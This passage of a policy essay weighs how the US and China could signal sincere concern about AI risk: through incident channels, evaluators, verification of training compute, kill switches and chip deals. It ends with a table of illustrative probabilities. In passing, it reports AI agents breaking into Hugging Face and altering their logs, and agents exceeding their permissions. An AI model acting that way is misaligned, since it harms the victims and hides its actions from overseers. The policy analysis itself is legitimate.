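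Elmgren and Koh call such a channel "among the lowest-cost instruments" available to either government. That is a good reason to build one, but it also makes joining weak evidence that a government fears AI, since a government without that fear would join too, if only to look responsible.

The threshold for reporting an incident affects how much each government could learn about the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, the attack would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but also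 more reports, which would give each government more chances to see how the other behaves. A channel reserved for catastrophes might go unused for years.

A government can share only the information it has. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the proposed channel with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement to exchange arms-control notices at any hour. Those centres work partly because the government that sends a notice also controls the weapons it describes. But private companies build frontier AI, and Washington only encourages them to submit their models for testing. Some of the 2026 break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concludes that a channel would be pointless without state regulation of AI companies.

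Without a domestic reporting duty, a government could still pass on what companies volunteer, so "pointless" goes a little far. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries but would start the channel anyway, because AI is advancing quickly and a channel takes time to build. But a domestic reporting duty would be stronger evidence of motive than the channel, because a law that made companies report serious incidents within days, with fines for silence, would embarrass them and expose them to lawsuits. A strategic government could join the channel without passing such a law, and would then seldom have anything awkward to report. If it did pass one, its rival could read the law but would find it harder to tell how strictly officials enforced it.

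A useful report also reveals sensitive information, which may include what a model can do, which customers it harmed, or how closely a government watches its own networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how the two sides protect such information. But a government that held back everything sensitive would struggle to show that an intrusion was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

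One answer is to send facts that the receiver can check at once, such as the network addresses the agents are using, the flaw they exploited and when they started. Chinese officials could compare these with their own logs and block the agents without learning how the model works. An attacker could send the same details as cover, but doing so would help the victim end the attack. Elmgren and Koh would send reports of clearly state-run attacks through other channels. But in the first hours of an intrusion, nobody may know whether a state is behind it, so the staff would have to accept reports before that was settled.

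The most informative use of the channel would be an early report of an embarrassing accident that the rival had not noticed. A sincere government would lose face and perhaps expose one of its leading companies, but it would get help containing the damage. A strategic one would keep quiet or report only what newspapers had already published, and would use the channel mainly to demand explanations. The receiver could compare when the report arrived with when its own experts found the intrusion. A late report would not prove concealment, since OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim.

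Warning the rival about a flaw in its own systems would be almost as strong a sign of sincerity. If Mythos found a flaw in the software of Chinese power stations, Washington could tell Beijing, and Chinese engineers could confirm it for themselves. Washington would be giving up a possible way into those power stations, which a government interested only in advantage would keep. It could give the warning without sharing the model. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo as calling Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. They report that Anthropic's programme for using Mythos to repair software has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

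How a government uses the channel when relations are bad would also help show whether it is sincere. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. Washington and Moscow used their own hotline dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. The US–China talks on avoiding accidents at sea are a more encouraging precedent. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take them as a model because dialogues of this kind last when meetings are regular and the scope is narrow. A working group from those talks met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, days after the new chip rule. A Chinese report of an AI accident that week would have been stronger evidence of good faith than one sent when relations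 were calm.

### Equal rules and a shared vocabulary

In August the Chinese state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian demanded equal rules for American AI companies. Meeting that demand would burden those companies and require Congress to act. If the US government were using safety talk only to hold China back, it would avoid binding rules and offer something like the voluntary White House accord. The Chinese government could tell the difference by reading the statute and seeing whether companies were fined under it.

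A federal duty to report incidents would meet part of this demand and give the channel the reports that Al-Sayed thinks it will lack. American officials could refuse other parts in good faith, because Chinese rules also cover political content. A fair version would cover only dangers that both governments recognise, such as AI-assisted hacking and agents that exceed their permissions.

The demand would also test Beijing. If Congress required audits for those shared dangers, Beijing would have to require the same audits of its own companies or admit that it had not really wanted equal rules.

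Agreeing on vocabulary would be easier. Godek and Elmgren list shared definitions of AI risks and incidents first among the four functions of their proposed dialogue, before routine information-sharing, notification procedures and joint reviews after an accident. Gong Ke made a similar suggestion in Hong Kong. A government might sign a glossary whether or not its safety talk was sincere, but the negotiations over it could be revealing. American officials might want to count the open release of a powerful model as an incident, and Chinese officials might want to list export controls as a safety risk, as a Chinese standards committee already has. Each definition would apply mainly to the other side. A better sign of sincerity would be a government accepting a definition that covered its own worst recent accident, which for Washington would be the attack on Hugging Face.

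### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Accepting the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would expose a company to the risk of leaks and bad publicity, and the company might have to delay a model that its rivals would have released. A company that wanted only the credit for being evaluated would choose friendly evaluators, limit what they saw, or keep a veto over what they published.

Officials in Beijing would see only the evaluators' reports, so it matters whether the laboratory can veto what the reports include. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an American laboratory is careful, and that evaluators would find a serious fault in 60% of careless laboratories and 10% of careful ones. If the evaluators publish everything, a clean report raises the analyst's estimate to 69%. If the laboratory can have faults removed before publication, every report is clean, so the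 estimate stays at 50%.

Even honest evaluators would have trouble persuading a foreign government. They would probably be American, and a Chinese analyst might assume they would protect an American company in a crisis. They could earn some trust by publishing findings that hurt the company hosting them, as the independent investigators of the Hugging Face attack did when they described how OpenAI's agents had altered their logs. An institute in a third country would be a more neutral judge, and the UK's AI Security Institute has already tested a leading Chinese open-weight model. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in 2024 to share such work, did not include China, an omission that MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

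If Beijing put evaluators inside Chinese laboratories and let them publish their findings, that would be harder to dismiss than another safety framework. Americans would still doubt the independence of evaluators who live under Communist Party rule.

### Checking a promise without copying the model

A "white-box" test lets the tester examine a model's weights, code and training data, while a "black-box" test only lets the tester give the model inputs and study its outputs. Deep white-box inspection would probably cross a red line for China because of its fear of espionage, according to Geopolitechs. Black-box tests would expose less information but provide weaker evidence. McGuire doubts that anyone could verify an agreement now, so a compromise on access might not satisfy him.

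The fear of espionage is easier to understand for unfinished models than for released ones. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so American engineers can already examine them in detail, while Chinese engineers can't examine closed American models the same way. A rule that let each country inspect the weights of the other's released models would therefore require more disclosure from OpenAI and Anthropic than from most Chinese laboratories. China's fear of espionage presumably concerns mainly training data, unreleased models and any government work that inspectors might find.

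Governments could also check the chips without inspecting the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would work this way. The paper comes from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so its proposed limits are far stricter than most governments would consider, but the same method could enforce looser ones.

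The proposed treaty measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unregulated. Training DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid companies from training a model that way again.

Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would first locate existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and then track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored data centre. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to those centres until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices that could report whether a chip was training a new model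 or running an old one. Washington and Beijing could each check independently, without relying on a shared inspectorate.

The arithmetic supports the sixteen-chip limit. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A government that wanted to cheat on the ban would have to wait a long time or combine many hidden clusters, and the more clusters it hid, the more likely someone would notice.

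Counting the operations used to train a model can't show whether it deceives its developers. The count also becomes less useful as researchers learn to train better models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research too, and enforce the restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers. Americans would doubt that a Chinese researcher could safely report a violation. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

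Accepting even a much looser version would be strong evidence of concern, because both governments would have to slow their best laboratories and let inspectors verify it. Either government might fear spies, as Khrushchev did, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of indifference. Some analysts think a two-power arrangement would also undercut Beijing's claim to speak for developing countries at the United Nations, which gives it another reason to hesitate.

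Some Americans at the unofficial talks have suggested building a "killing switch" into frontier systems. A public demonstration would show that the switch worked on one copy of a model, but not that every copy had one. Each government would also want to be sure that the other could not use the switch to shut down its systems.

### Foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a country uses a huge AI lead to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that costly signals alone could reassure a rival that feared this, because an aggressive government would gain so much from being believed that it might send the same signals.

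Part of the difficulty has been called the power shift problem, because a signal sent today has to remain convincing after AI has changed what its sender can do. Suppose Washington deposited $100 billion abroad and agreed to forfeit the money if it broke a promise. That is a large sum now, but losing it would matter much less if AI had made the American economy ten times bigger.

A foreclosure guarantee is an action that would make trampling very difficult or impossible, even if the government later wanted to do it. A change of president would matter less, because the new president would be under the same constraint. Patell and Guest consider measures including limits on war powers, internal rules for using AI, and instructions to AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. A later administration could probably undo any of those. Hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain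 abilities would come closer to a guarantee, if nobody could replace it.

Beijing would still have to see that the option was gone, perhaps by inspecting the American military's systems. Washington, in turn, would complain about espionage. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance may be enough, since adversaries are unsure whether total dominance is possible and need only be confident enough not to start a preventive war. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability when it could have tried to build forces that would win a war.

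A foreclosure guarantee would reduce the harm an insincere American government could do. Whether Washington fears runaway AI would therefore become a less urgent question for Beijing, though the guarantee would not answer it. The same reasoning would apply to China if it took the lead, although Patell and Guest write only about American restraint.

### Chips for safety

Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety agreement. One argument for this is that Beijing wants advanced chips and has so far agreed to nothing that would slow its laboratories, so Washington may have to offer something equally valuable. The main objection is that China could stop enforcing the rules and keep the chips. Washington could reduce that risk by releasing chips in batches, each after inspectors had confirmed the previous step.

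A trade of American technology for safety rules would reveal little about Beijing's motives but more about Washington's. A government that used safety as a pretext for denying China technology would not make that trade. One that wanted to please Nvidia might, but it would probably not insist on strict inspections.

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips and safety separate, and they reject offering China better chips in exchange for limits on its open-weight models. They prefer what Matt Sheehan calls "parallel" action, with each country testing its models for its own reasons. Such testing would be better evidence of concern about safety, but Beijing might not do much. And if Chinese officials expected a chip deal to follow, cooperating without one could be a way of preparing for it.

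Beijing doesn't need safety talk to bargain over chips. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, just after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Those minerals matter to American industry, so the threat to withhold them gives Beijing more leverage than a promise about AI safety would. This is a modest reason to doubt that its safety talk is mainly a bid for chips.

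McGuire would tighten the controls first and negotiate from a longer lead. Tightening them would reveal nothing new about Washington. If Beijing then accepted limits, fear of falling further behind could explain its decision as well as fear of AI could. The one good test in his plan would be whether the United States limited its own laboratories while it held a lead of eighteen months or more. If it did, Chinese analysts would have to take that seriously. A promise to do so later is easy to make, unless Congress writes the limits and the size of the lead that would trigger them into law beforehand.

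Keeping chips out of the first agreements would therefore suit a government that mainly wants to learn its rival's motives, while a trade that includes chips would suit one that mainly wants strict limits.

### The steps ranked

The percentages below are illustrative judgements, since nobody has measured how often worried and unworried governments do these things. They assume an observer who initially sees a 30% chance that the other government is sincerely worried about AI. Foreclosure guarantees are not included because they would restrain a government whether or not it was worried.

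Failing to take a step near the top of the table is only weak evidence that a government is insincere, because most sincere governments would not take it either. Refusing monitored limits would lower the observer's belief that the government is sincere only from 30% to 27%. Refusing to join the incident channel would lower it more, as silence did in the earlier speech example.

| Step | Chance if worried | Chance if not worried | Belief after seeing it | Reasoning |
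|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its own embarrassing accident before the rival finds it | 40% | 5% | 77% | It loses face, and the rival can check the timing |
| Tells the rival about an unknown flaw in the rival's systems | 30% | 5% | 72% | It gives up a way in, and the rival's engineers can confirm the flaw |
| Accepts monitored limits on its own largest training runs | 15% | 3% | 68% | It slows its best laboratories, but fear of spying would stop many sincere governments |
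| Lets outside evaluators publish the faults they find in its laboratories | 30% | 10% | 56% | Its companies suffer, but the rival has to trust the evaluators |
| Gives up part of its lead, for example by easing chip controls, for limits it can check | 20% | 8% | 52% | A government using safety as a pretext would refuse, but one that wanted the sales might agree |
| Makes its companies report serious incidents by law | 60% | 30% | 46% | Companies bear the burden, but voters may want the law anyway and enforcement is hard to see |
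| Accepts a definition of "incident" that covers its own past accidents | 70% | 50% | 38% | It is embarrassing but requires little further action |
| Adopts safety rules in return for chips | 90% | 80% | 33% | The reward attracts both kinds of government |
| Joins the incident channel | 95% | 90% | 31% | Joining is easy and looks responsible |
| Promises human control of AI or denies hostile aims | 95% | 95% | 30% | Either kind of government would say it |
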